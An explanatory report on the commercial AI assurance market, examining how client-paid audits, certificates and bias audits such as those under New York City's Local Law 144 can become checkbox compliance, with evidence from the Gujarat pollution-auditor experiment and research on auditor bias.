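# Commercial AI assurance: vendor incentives and the risk of checkbox compliance

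## What AI assurance vendors sell, and who relies on it

Commercial AI assurance firms sell evidence about an AI system, or the company behind it, to help other people decide how far to trust it. Their products range from software that screens a chatbot's replies to certificates that a company can show its customers. The buyer is usually the company being assessed. It picks the assessor, agrees on what the assessor will examine and pays for the work, much as companies pay the accountants who audit their books. Customers, insurers, regulators and courts may then act on the result without seeing the evidence for it. Critics worry that this leads to checkbox compliance, in which a company meets the formal terms of an assessment but outsiders learn little about whether its system is safe.

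### One chatbot and the people around it

In an invented but ordinary case, a bank wants a chatbot to answer questions about fees, missed payments and disputed charges. It rents a language model from the developer, the AI company that trained the model and sells access to it. The bank is the deployer because it puts the system to use. It also buys a guardrail, which is software that reads each incoming message and outgoing reply and blocks or flags some of them. Then it hires an audit firm to examine the chatbot. The audit firm is an assessor, as is any outside firm that audits, tests, evaluates or certifies.

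The bank runs the store card for a chain of furniture shops. Before the chain lets the chatbot talk to its cardholders, it asks for proof that the system is safe, and the bank sends a certificate. The chain is the relying party, and it acts on the assessor's conclusion without seeing the evidence.

The bank, which chose and paid the assessor, sees the full report, including the weaknesses the assessor found, while the chain sees only a page or two. What the assessor could examine depends partly on the developer, which owns the model and may not allow inspection. In *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of UK regulators, reported that sellers of assurance struggled to access clients' systems and data, especially where an outside developer had supplied the AI. The developer's own safety claims may have had no outside check either. In *Guardrails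 for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of independent verification of such claims among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety.

If the chatbot tells a cardholder that skipping a payment costs nothing, and the cardholder skips one, the cardholder pays the late fee and gets a mark on their credit record. The shops lose some goodwill and the bank may have to handle a complaint, while the assessor keeps its fee. The cardholder has the most to lose but had no part in choosing the assessor or deciding what it would examine.

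### What the bank can buy

The guardrail is a safeguard, while most of the other products are ways of examining one. It is often a small AI model that gives each message a risk score and blocks anything above a threshold. It can block harmless messages (false positives) or let harmful ones through (false negatives). If its log shows no alarms for a month, the bank knows only that nothing scored above the threshold. The log doesn't record the harmful replies that the guardrail missed, which could easily include the wrong answer about the late fee, since that answer is polite and on topic.

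Red-team testing means paying people to make the system fail. The testers might try to get the chatbot to reveal another customer's balance or promise a refund that the bank does not owe. Security firms have long done similar work on ordinary software, called penetration testing, and now do it on AI too. Fifty AI security firms answered a survey for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. They mentioned penetration testing more than any other service, often with AI-specific variants such as red teaming, according to the department's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026). A clean result means that these testers, with the hours and access the bank paid for, did not break this version of the system. Another team might have broken it in a week, or the same team might break it after the developer's next update.

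Governance software lists the bank's AI systems, names an owner for each, stores risk assessments and matches documents to legal requirements. A dashboard with every item complete means that staff have filled in the records, but it doesn't mean that anyone has tested the chatbot.

In an audit against criteria, the assessor compares the system, or the way the bank runs it, with a written set of requirements. These may come from a law, a public standard or a private one such as AIUC-1, which an insurance start-up wrote for AI agents. A clean audit means that the assessor found the requirements met for the systems, risks and period in scope. The client helps set that scope, and Danielle Supkis Cheek, an executive at the audit-software company Caseware, calls the preliminary talks "scope negotiation" in Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*. An audit that covers discrimination between customers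 but not the accuracy of statements about fees can be careful and correct and still have no bearing on the cardholder's loss.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to have policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and a routine for correcting and improving them. A certification body visits, checks the organisation's practice against the standard and issues a certificate, normally with yearly follow-up visits. The certificate means that the organisation has a working management system for the activities named on it. The standard does not set a minimum quality for an AI system's outputs. Good management plausibly leads to good system behaviour, but researchers have not yet measured this link well. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed an assessment that examines both how an organisation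 builds a system and what the system produces. They rely on the "widely accepted premise" that process shapes behaviour, and they acknowledge that proving it would take long studies across many fields.

SOC 2 is older and comes from accountancy. In a SOC 2 report an accountant gives an opinion, called an attestation, on a service company's internal controls, such as those on who can reach customer data or how the company recovers from an outage. The report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type 1 report the accountant judges the design of the controls on one date, and for a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period of months. A SOC 3 report is a version for general readers. A clean SOC 2 report from the chatbot's supplier would give the bank some reason to think that strangers cannot easily get at its customers' conversations,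 but the accountant can reach that opinion without reading any of the chatbot's replies about late fees. Journal of Accountancy, whose publisher represents the accountants who sell these reports, expects AI assessments to resemble them. It expects tests of what a system does to be more likely at developers, and checks on governance to be more likely at deployers such as the bank.

The name of an AI assurance service is a poor guide to what it includes, so two banks that each bought an "AI audit" may have received quite different things. Sellers told the DRCF that there is no agreed definition of which services count as AI assurance, and their own ranged from light advice to checks covering a system from design to use. Kim and colleagues reserve "audit" for a check on outcomes and use "assurance" for something wider. Supkis Cheek's company sells an "evaluation report" and avoids the word "assurance"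 because some jurisdictions regulate the term.

### Who sells it, and how large the market is

The best official count of the wider assurance market is still the one in DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (November 2024). The consultancy Frontier Economics, which made the estimate for the government, found 524 UK suppliers with about 12,600 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added (the value of what firms produce minus the cost of what they buy in).

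| Type of supplier | Firms |
|---|---|
| AI developers that also supply assurance | 225 |
| Diversified firms, with assurance as one line among others | 182 |
| Specialist assurance companies | 84 |
| In-house adopters | 33 |

Nearly half of the companies in the "assurance market" (258 of 524) are developers and in-house adopters, which build or use AI themselves. DSIT suggests that developers lead because they can see inside their own models, which outsiders often cannot do. The specialists are mostly very small firms and account for about £360 million of the total. An earlier government study had found only 17 of them. The count of 524 excludes non-profits such as METR, a research group that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and whose influence has little to do with its turnover.

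DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) repeated the 2024 figures but raised the forecast for 2035. The earlier study projected a market of £6.53 billion if recent growth continued, while the roadmap projects £18.8 billion if barriers to AI adoption fall away. DSIT says it wants the industry to grow, and the gap between its two forecasts shows how uncertain the market's size in 2035 is.

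For AI security alone, DSIT reported 111 providers in the UK in July 2026, up from 66 in 2025. The two numbers come from separate studies, so some of the rise may reflect better searching. Counts also depend on definitions. In ordinary software security, analysts using public data had classed 9% of firms as specialists, but when a survey team asked 200 firms directly, 71% said they were specialists. The survey team thought the second figure was closer to the truth, though firms selling these services have an obvious reason to call themselves specialists.

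Security companies applied their existing methods to AI. The larger ones now offer everything from attack testing to governance advice, while small ones tend to sell one or two services. Of 236 AI security services in the survey, 35% were free and 37% cost £50,000 a year or more. Certification bodies such as BSI sell audits against ISO/IEC 42001. The large accountancy firms entered the market later. Kissin (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* that Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing AI assurance services and hoped to draw on their reputations in financial audit. EY's Pragasen Morgan was more cautious, saying that none of the Big Four was ready to give complete assurance over an AI model, partly because the firm could face large claims if an assured product went wrong.

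### Why buyers cannot easily judge quality

AI assurance resembles what economists call a credence good, one whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even after using it. One reason is that serious failures can be so rare that a year without any tells the buyer little. Suppose a bank's chatbot handles 50,000 conversations a year, and each conversation independently has the same small probability *p* of a serious failure. The chance of a year without any is (1 − *p*)^50,000. If *p* is one in 100,000, that chance is about 61%. For a system ten times safer, it is about 95%. If the bank initially thought it was equally likely to have bought either system, a year without failures should raise its probability of having the safer one to only about 61%. To rule out the worse failure rate with 95% confidence, it would need roughly 300,000 conversations without a failure, or six years of traffic.

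Testing before launch has the same problem. If an assessor samples 500 typical conversations and finds no serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% at the same level of confidence, which would mean 300 serious failures a year. Skilled testers do better than random sampling because they look for weak points, but the result then depends on their skill, which the bank cannot see.

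These sums are also too optimistic. They assume that somebody notices every failure, but the cardholder may pay the fee and never connect it with the chatbot. They also assume a fixed system, but the developer may change the underlying model. The models are erratic in a way that older software was not. *Where are we now with AI assurance*, from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, points out that similar inputs can produce different outputs. A single failure is also hard to interpret, since a competent assessor will sometimes pass a system that later goes wrong.

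Buyers could avoid some of this if they had a record of which methods work, but they mostly lack one. Kim and colleagues found that most existing approaches to evaluating AI come without evidence that they are usable or effective. In 2024 DSIT found that the UK had no system for checking that assurance products can identify and reduce harm. It cited a World Privacy Forum review in which 38% of AI governance tools mentioned, recommended or used problematic measures. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* lists information asymmetries, where one side of a deal knows more than the other, as one of four barriers holding the market back. Relying parties are worse placed than buyers and tend to use indirect signs of quality. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups, for example, judged technology by familiar brands, word of mouth and certification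 marks.

### Why companies buy it anyway

Some buyers do want to know whether a system works. In defence, where a mistake can have serious consequences, techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* lists the need to check AI suppliers' claims among the sources of demand, though techUK is a trade body with an interest in promoting assurance firms. The AI security firms in DSIT's 2026 survey said that clients mainly wanted protection from data breaches and other attacks. This is evidence of real concern, but it comes from firms describing their own customers, and the concern is about security rather than wrong answers.

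Clients also buy assurance for reasons that have less to do with finding faults. Sellers told the DRCF that clients came to them mainly because of reputation, but that law was becoming a more important reason. The EU's AI Act and New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, both create work for assessors. British banks may face pressure through their managers. JD Supra's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI* reports that MPs have asked the financial regulator to spell out the level of assurance it expects from senior managers over harm from AI. But in a July 2025 report, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, expected the turn towards deregulation to weaken compliance as a motive, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*.

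Procurement works more directly, because the furniture chain asks for a certificate and the bank gets one. Just under half of the providers in DSIT's 2026 survey named contractual obligations as a reason for clients' interest, and some had seen that interest rise and fall with the contract cycle. Insurers could have a similar effect by refusing cover or charging more for it. Kissin reported that by mid-2025 some had begun to insure companies against losses from malfunctioning chatbots. But when the survey team asked AI security firms what would increase business, one suggestion was that cyber insurers start requiring particular measures, which implies that many did not yet do so.

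A bank that wants to know whether its chatbot misleads cardholders has reason to pay more for an assessor who is good at finding out. But if the bank needs a certificate by the end of the month to keep a furniture chain's business, it can use any certificate the chain will accept, and a long list of faults would only delay the certificate.

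## Checkbox compliance: when a pass carries little information

The furniture chain has a certificate for the bank's chatbot and wants to know whether the chatbot is safe. The certificate helps only if an unsafe chatbot would probably have failed to get one. In checkbox compliance, good and bad systems pass at nearly the same rate, so the chain learns little from a pass, however carefully the assessor worked.

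Suppose 1,000 companies each submit a chatbot to an assessor, and 800 of the chatbots are adequate. The assessor passes 98% of the adequate ones, or 784. If it also passes 90% of the 200 inadequate ones, it issues 964 certificates, about 81% of them to adequate chatbots. A buyer could have assumed that 80% were adequate without any audit. If the assessor passes only 20% of the inadequate ones, it issues 824 certificates, about 95% of them to adequate chatbots.

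A pass multiplies the odds that a system is adequate, here 4 to 1 before the audit, by the share of adequate systems that pass divided by the share of inadequate systems that pass. This multiplier is 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, for the lax assessor and 0.98/0.20, or 4.9, for the strict one. Most of the value of a pass therefore comes from the assessor's willingness to fail inadequate systems. Even if the lax assessor passed every adequate chatbot, a pass would raise the chain's confidence only to about 82%.

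The chain cannot see these rates, and the two certificates look the same. A published record of failures would give it some evidence of which assessor is stricter, since the lax one fails 36 companies in 1,000 and the strict one fails 176. But an assessor may also fail few companies because its clients are good.

Several other things can go wrong with a certificate, and they need different remedies. A bank that invents its test results commits fraud, and an investigator can look for the lie, but checkbox compliance often involves no lie. A competent assessor can also make an honest mistake, and even the strict one above passed 40 bad chatbots. A bank may do only the minimum that the criteria require, but that minimum is very useful if it includes correct statements about fees. A narrow audit whose limits are printed on the first page may be very informative about what it covers.

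### Auditing the paperwork

An assessor can test a bank chatbot's answers or ask whether the bank has a policy on testing them. Asking for the policy is cheaper and leads to fewer arguments. But a bank whose chatbot misstates late fees can write that policy as easily as a bank whose chatbot gets them right, so both pass this check.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, described a similar habit in *The Audit Society* (1997). Audits had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. The auditors could not easily judge a surgeon's or a teacher's work, so they examined the organisation's own systems for controlling it. Organisations then reshaped themselves to be easy to audit. Some set up a unit to deal with the auditors while everyone else carried on as before. In others, staff organised their work around the audited measures.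 Power called audits "rituals of verification" because they could reassure people whether or not they uncovered much. This can happen even with sincere auditors if they lack a good way of examining the work itself, as assessors of AI systems often do.

Research on employment law explains why companies build such systems. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil-rights laws that banned discrimination without spelling out what employers had to do. Many created equal-opportunity offices and written grievance procedures. These were a form of symbolic compliance, since they showed attention to the law but did not necessarily change hiring. In later work, Edelman and colleagues found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked, so employers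 had in effect helped write the standard that courts applied to them.

Some compliance structures have worked, though. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training did little to raise the share of women and Black people in management, while making particular people or committees responsible for diversity did more. So an office or policy may matter, but an assessor who finds one still has to check what it does.

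### Scope, timing and targets

A pass can carry little information even when the assessor tests real behaviour, because the client can influence what is tested. The bank may submit the chatbot's answers on opening hours and leave out those on missed payments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. It calls for auditors to choose the measures themselves instead of confirming results on measures the company picked. Some of its authors work for organisations that test AI systems or sell assurance, so they have a stake in the more demanding audits they propose.

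A pass also becomes less informative as the system changes. An assessor examines the chatbot in March, the developer updates the model in April, and the certificate stays on the bank's website until the following spring. Brundage and colleagues write that an accurate conclusion about a fast-changing system may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding come with a list of the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. They think governance changes slowly enough for periodic review, but a model's behaviour needs continuous automated checks.

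A measure can also lose its meaning because people aim at it. The economist Charles Goodhart and the psychologist Donald Campbell each described how a measure becomes less reliable once decisions depend on it. Suppose an assessor always tests chatbots with the same 200 questions about fees. At first, a high score suggests that the chatbot understands fees. Once a supplier knows the questions, it can tune its chatbot to them, and a high score then shows mainly that the supplier had the list.

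### New York City's bias audits

The best-documented case in AI is New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and the rules in its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* took effect on July 5, 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool to screen candidates must obtain an independent bias audit every year, post a summary on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

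The audit compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool selects people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that moves forward; if it scores them, the auditor uses the share that scores above the median of the whole sample. Each group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest group's rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination.

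Local Law 144 has no pass mark. An employer complies by posting its impact ratios, whether the lowest is 0.95 or 0.4, and may keep using the tool. Applicants therefore cannot tell from compliance alone whether a tool is biased. They have to rely on the numbers in the audit, which also have weaknesses.

The median test can miss bias among the top-ranked candidates. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, 18 of them could still be men. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) used theoretical cases and real recruitment data to show that the law's scoring measures can understate bias in this way. They work for Holistic AI, which sells these audits, so they were criticising a measure their company has to use.

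Missing data can matter more. Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning group, collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and November 2024. In 83% of them, the tool had assessed people whose sex or race was not recorded. The researchers tested how the results could change if all those people belonged to one group. In the example above, if another 30 applicants had not stated their sex, all were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 40/130 and their impact ratio about 0.62. If all 30 advanced, the ratio would be about 1.08. The published 0.8 is therefore consistent with a large disadvantage for women or none at all. Across the audits that gave enough detail, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this extreme assumption. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that people with missing data were distributed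 like everyone else.

A few audits had almost no connection with real hiring. When an employer lacks enough data from actual use, the rules allow "test data", which 16% of the audit reports relied on. At least one auditor used a random number generator to score imaginary applicants. Random scores favour no group in the long run, so such an audit would give much the same result for a fair tool and a biased one. Another auditor passed tools under its own standards, including some for which most applicants' demographic data was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool in any respect.

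The yearly audit cycle did not keep the evidence current either. The team could find 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023, and some of those successors appeared to reuse data from the same period as the 2023 reports.

### Who decides whether a tool is covered

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Coverage therefore depends on how each employer uses the tool, and the employer is the one who knows that. Two companies can use the same software and reach opposite answers about whether the law applies to them. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, points out that a company can properly treat itself as outside the law if human managers play the predominant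 role.

*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) analysed 46 public comments on the draft rules and found that software vendors had lobbied for narrower definitions and more control over the audits. Civil-society groups had warned that the phrase "substantially assist" would let employers declare themselves exempt. Some of the paper's authors had submitted comments themselves, so they were not neutral about the outcome. But the wording stayed, and the result was close to what the groups had warned about.

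In late 2023, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits as a job applicant would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The study counted 18 employers with an audit report, 13 with a notice about the tool, and only 11 with both, including a few documents found through follow-up emails. The sample leaned towards employers of Cornell University graduates, so rates may differ in lower-paid work.

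The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or might have an audit it has not posted. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

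Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8. Yet *Auditing Work* reports that auditors said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold bad results, because a posted ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue, while the fine for not posting is at most $1,500 per violation per day. In the larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, however, 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit reports many ratios, so that share can be high even if most ratios are above 0.8. Still, it shows that some employers do publish unfavorable results, so selective posting is probably common but not universal.

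### What the auditors reported

*Auditing Work* is based on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Most liked the law's aim but thought it was a poor way to audit. They disagreed about what an auditor's role was. Some only calculated the ratios, while others also helped clients prepare or advised them on what to fix. In some early cases, another department of the employer being audited did the audit and counted as independent.

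The auditors' main practical problem was getting data. The law binds employers, but the vendor usually holds the data. Auditors had to press vendors for it, and non-disclosure agreements between clients and vendors sometimes made it harder to get. One client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male. The rules also gave little guidance on choosing data. One auditor said a firm acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that they would never do it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, attribute this freedom to the rules, which do not specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone, the whole hiring process or some part of it, and which leave the auditor to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

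These interviews are good evidence of what the rules permit but weaker evidence of how often anyone exploits them. Some auditors with published work declined to be interviewed, and those who agreed had little reason to admit to picking favourable rows.

### Enforcement, and the law today

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the system ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP had looked at the posted audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. No court has tested these possible breaches, but the gap suggests that a clean review by DCWP meant very little.

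DCWP relied mostly on complaints and received very few, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, which is one likely reason for the low number. Applicants also have trouble knowing they have anything to complain about, since the employer decides whether to tell them about the tool.

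The law was still in force in late 2026. It still set no pass mark and left employers to decide whether it covered them. DCWP has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, came from federal consumer protection. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has more money and staff and a new division for data-heavy investigations, and recommends that companies list the hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's plan for AI emphasizes enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale and DLA Piper sell advice to the companies they are warning, and the Washington Legal Foundation published work by lawyers who do the same, so all three have some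 interest in making enforcement sound imminent. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025.

Tougher enforcement could produce more and better audits, but it would not by itself make a biased tool fail, because the law does not define a failing result. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees, and Fisher Phillips describes proposed state bills that would close the gap in coverage. Connecticut's rules, which start in October 2027, borrow from the New York law but require disclosure rather than an audit.

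### When a checklist is worth having

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, concludes in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that the New York law was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. But Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found employers avoiding AI hiring tools even without enforcement, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, since human recruiters can be biased too and the law does not require anyone to audit them.

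The law also had benefits. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) credits it with giving auditors a common test, and reports auditors' accounts of clients that went on to adopt wider safeguards. One auditor interviewed said the work gave companies a single document describing their AI system, which some had lacked. The auditors were describing the benefits of a service they sell, but the claim is plausible. The required records also let outsiders check employers and audits. The Comptroller could flag 17 potential problems because the law had told employers what to post, and researchers could show how much missing data mattered because the audits had to report how much was missing.

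A checklist can do good by changing what companies do, even when a pass carries little information. Suppose that half of the 200 inadequate chatbots among the 1,000 belong to companies that have never tested anything. A checklist that demands test records fails those 100 chatbots, and if the other 900 pass, a pass raises the chain's confidence to about 89%. If the failed companies learn to produce records without testing, everyone passes and the chain's confidence drops back to about 80%. If they instead start testing and repair their chatbots, 900 of the 1,000 are now adequate. All 1,000 pass, so a pass no longer helps the chain tell good chatbots from bad ones, but its customers are safer because fewer chatbots are inadequate.

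The case for checklists is therefore strongest where many companies start from very little and where ticking the box is hard without doing the work. A dated log of wrong answers and their corrections is a better requirement than a policy on accuracy, because it is harder to invent and an inspector can compare it with real conversations. Someone also has to make that comparison. Assurance sellers told the DRCF that standards tend to become checkbox exercises without enforceable rules, and that enforcers have no baseline when laws lack standards. These sellers would profit from having both, but New York's experience supports their claim. For two years the city had written requirements and a fine, but its agency seldom checked whether companies complied.

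## Conflict of interest when the client pays the assessor

The main worry about the client-pays model, in which a company chooses and pays the firm that assesses it, is that a company that fails can hire a different assessor next year. The furniture chain wants an assessor that will fail a bad chatbot, but the bank chooses the assessor. In the example of 1,000 chatbots, the strict assessor fails 176 companies and the lax one fails 36, so the strict assessor could lose more customers.

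### When leniency pays

The bank can replace its assessor, and is more likely to do so after an unfavourable report, either because it thinks the report unfair or because it still needs a certificate. If the assessor passes a bad chatbot, outsiders will seldom find out, since many of the chatbot's errors may go unnoticed. So an assessor may earn more by being lenient than by being honest.

Whether it does depends on four quantities. Let V be the profit the assessor expects from keeping the client, and q the added chance of losing the client after a bad report. An honest bad report then costs the assessor q × V on average. Let p be the chance that someone exposes a lenient report, and R what the assessor would then lose through departing clients, lawsuits or a withdrawn licence. Leniency costs p × R on average, so honesty pays when

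p × R > q × V

Suppose the bank's business is worth $200,000 to the assessor, an unfavorable report raises the chance of losing it by 50 percentage points, and being exposed for leniency would cost the assessor $3 million. An honest unfavorable report then costs the assessor $100,000 on average. Leniency costs an average of $60,000 if the chance of exposure is 2%, and $150,000 if it is 5%. The assessor therefore loses less by being lenient when the chance of exposure is below about 3.3%.

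The condition matters only when an honest report would be unfavourable, since a sound chatbot can pass an honest assessment. The condition also omits the cost of testing, most of which an assessor can skip if it has already decided to pass the chatbot. If proper testing costs $40,000 more than cursory testing, honesty costs the assessor $140,000 in all, and the chance of exposure has to exceed about 4.7% for honesty to be more profitable.

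Small assessors may have less to lose from exposure. If R is mostly lost business, $3 million is the value of 15 clients like the bank. An assessor with six such clients has only five others to lose, worth $1 million in total, so honesty is more profitable only if the chance of exposure is above 10%.

Many assessors would refuse to sign a misleading report for any fee. But the market can reward leniency even if no assessor is lenient on purpose. If some assessors are by temperament a little more generous than others, they will tend to keep more clients and grow, while the stricter ones shrink.

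### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that this pressure changes what auditors report comes from pollution audits of factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney, and sent the results to the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor.

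The system's safeguards required auditors to renew their certification every two years, barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off anyone who filed false reports. Yet plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

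The experiment covered all 473 plants in two regions that were eligible for these audits. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, which covered the cost of real measurements and left a small profit.
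- Technicians from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew this could happen.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. The least accurate quarter earned about $700 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the most accurate half $1,050.

Late in the second year, the technicians also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported pollution with a second measurement in both groups. The table shows the share of readings for suspended particulates (soot and dust in chimney smoke) that fell just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

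| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported only 7% of plants as over the particulate limit, but 59% were over it in the repeat readings. A report just inside the limit was presumably less likely to attract attention than a report of a very clean plant. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

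Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore came at least partly from the change in incentives, not just from better auditors joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than those under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants. The worst polluters had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator usually warned a plant of closure or ordered its power cut off when readings were more than ten times the limit, but seldom did either for a small violation. A few extremely dirty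 plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the estimated reduction to about 0.11 standard deviations.

### What the experiment cannot separate

Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, the higher fee or the repeat readings, because the new rules came as a package and the sample was too small to test each part separately. Accuracy bonuses began only in the second year, and the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped at the same time, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else may have changed too. There is also tentative evidence that auditors under the old rules became more accurate after a surprise recheck.

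In the honesty condition, random assignment brings q close to zero, because a bad report can no longer lose the client. Repeat readings raise p, and the bonus adds to what an inaccurate auditor loses. The researchers argue that each part depends on the others. Auditors could accept a higher fee without doing more work if nobody checked them. Checks alone would leave plants free to hire auditors known for leniency, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the measurements. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. A government that changed only who pays AI assessors could not count on getting Gujarat's results.

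Gujarat also had two advantages that AI assurance often lacks. Its regulator acted on what it learned, and had cut off utilities at about a tenth of these plants in the year before the study. Its auditors also measured a quantity that a second technician could measure again. Some AI tests could be repeated in the same way. A second assessor could put the same 500 questions to the same version of the bank's chatbot and compare the results, if somebody had kept that version. It would be much harder to repeat a judgement that the bank's risk management is adequate.

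### Bias that the assessor does not notice

An honest assessor can favour a client without noticing, unlike an auditor who knowingly invents a pollution reading. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this "moral seduction" and argues that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether auditors' judgments depend on who hires them, using 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor. This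 gap appeared even though no money depended on the answer and nobody had met a client. The auditors were also on their guard, since their consent form mentioned "independence and bias" and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a criminal conviction. However, the gap is modest, and the auditors' own valuations of the items in dispute did not differ clearly between the groups.

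Researchers looked for the cause in two laboratory experiments, each with 112 volunteers who played the buyer or seller of a company, or an agent advising one of them. The agents first advised their side and then privately estimated the company's value, with a cash reward for coming close to a panel of experts' valuation, which was $14 million. In the first experiment, sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The bias appeared even among agents on a fixed fee, who gained nothing from favouring their side. In the second, where every agent had a fixed fee, sellers' agents thought their role had raised their estimates by about $1.1 million, but the estimates were about $2.5 million above the experts' valuation.

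If this happens to assessors, paying them from a central pool would not be enough, because they could still adopt the client's view of the system. Heavier penalties would not help much either, since people who believe they are being fair see no reason to change. But the laboratory evidence is limited. Each experiment had only 56 agents across three conditions, so it could easily have missed a real effect of pay. The volunteers also faced no lawsuits or professional discipline, and some may have wanted their private estimates to match the advice they had just given.

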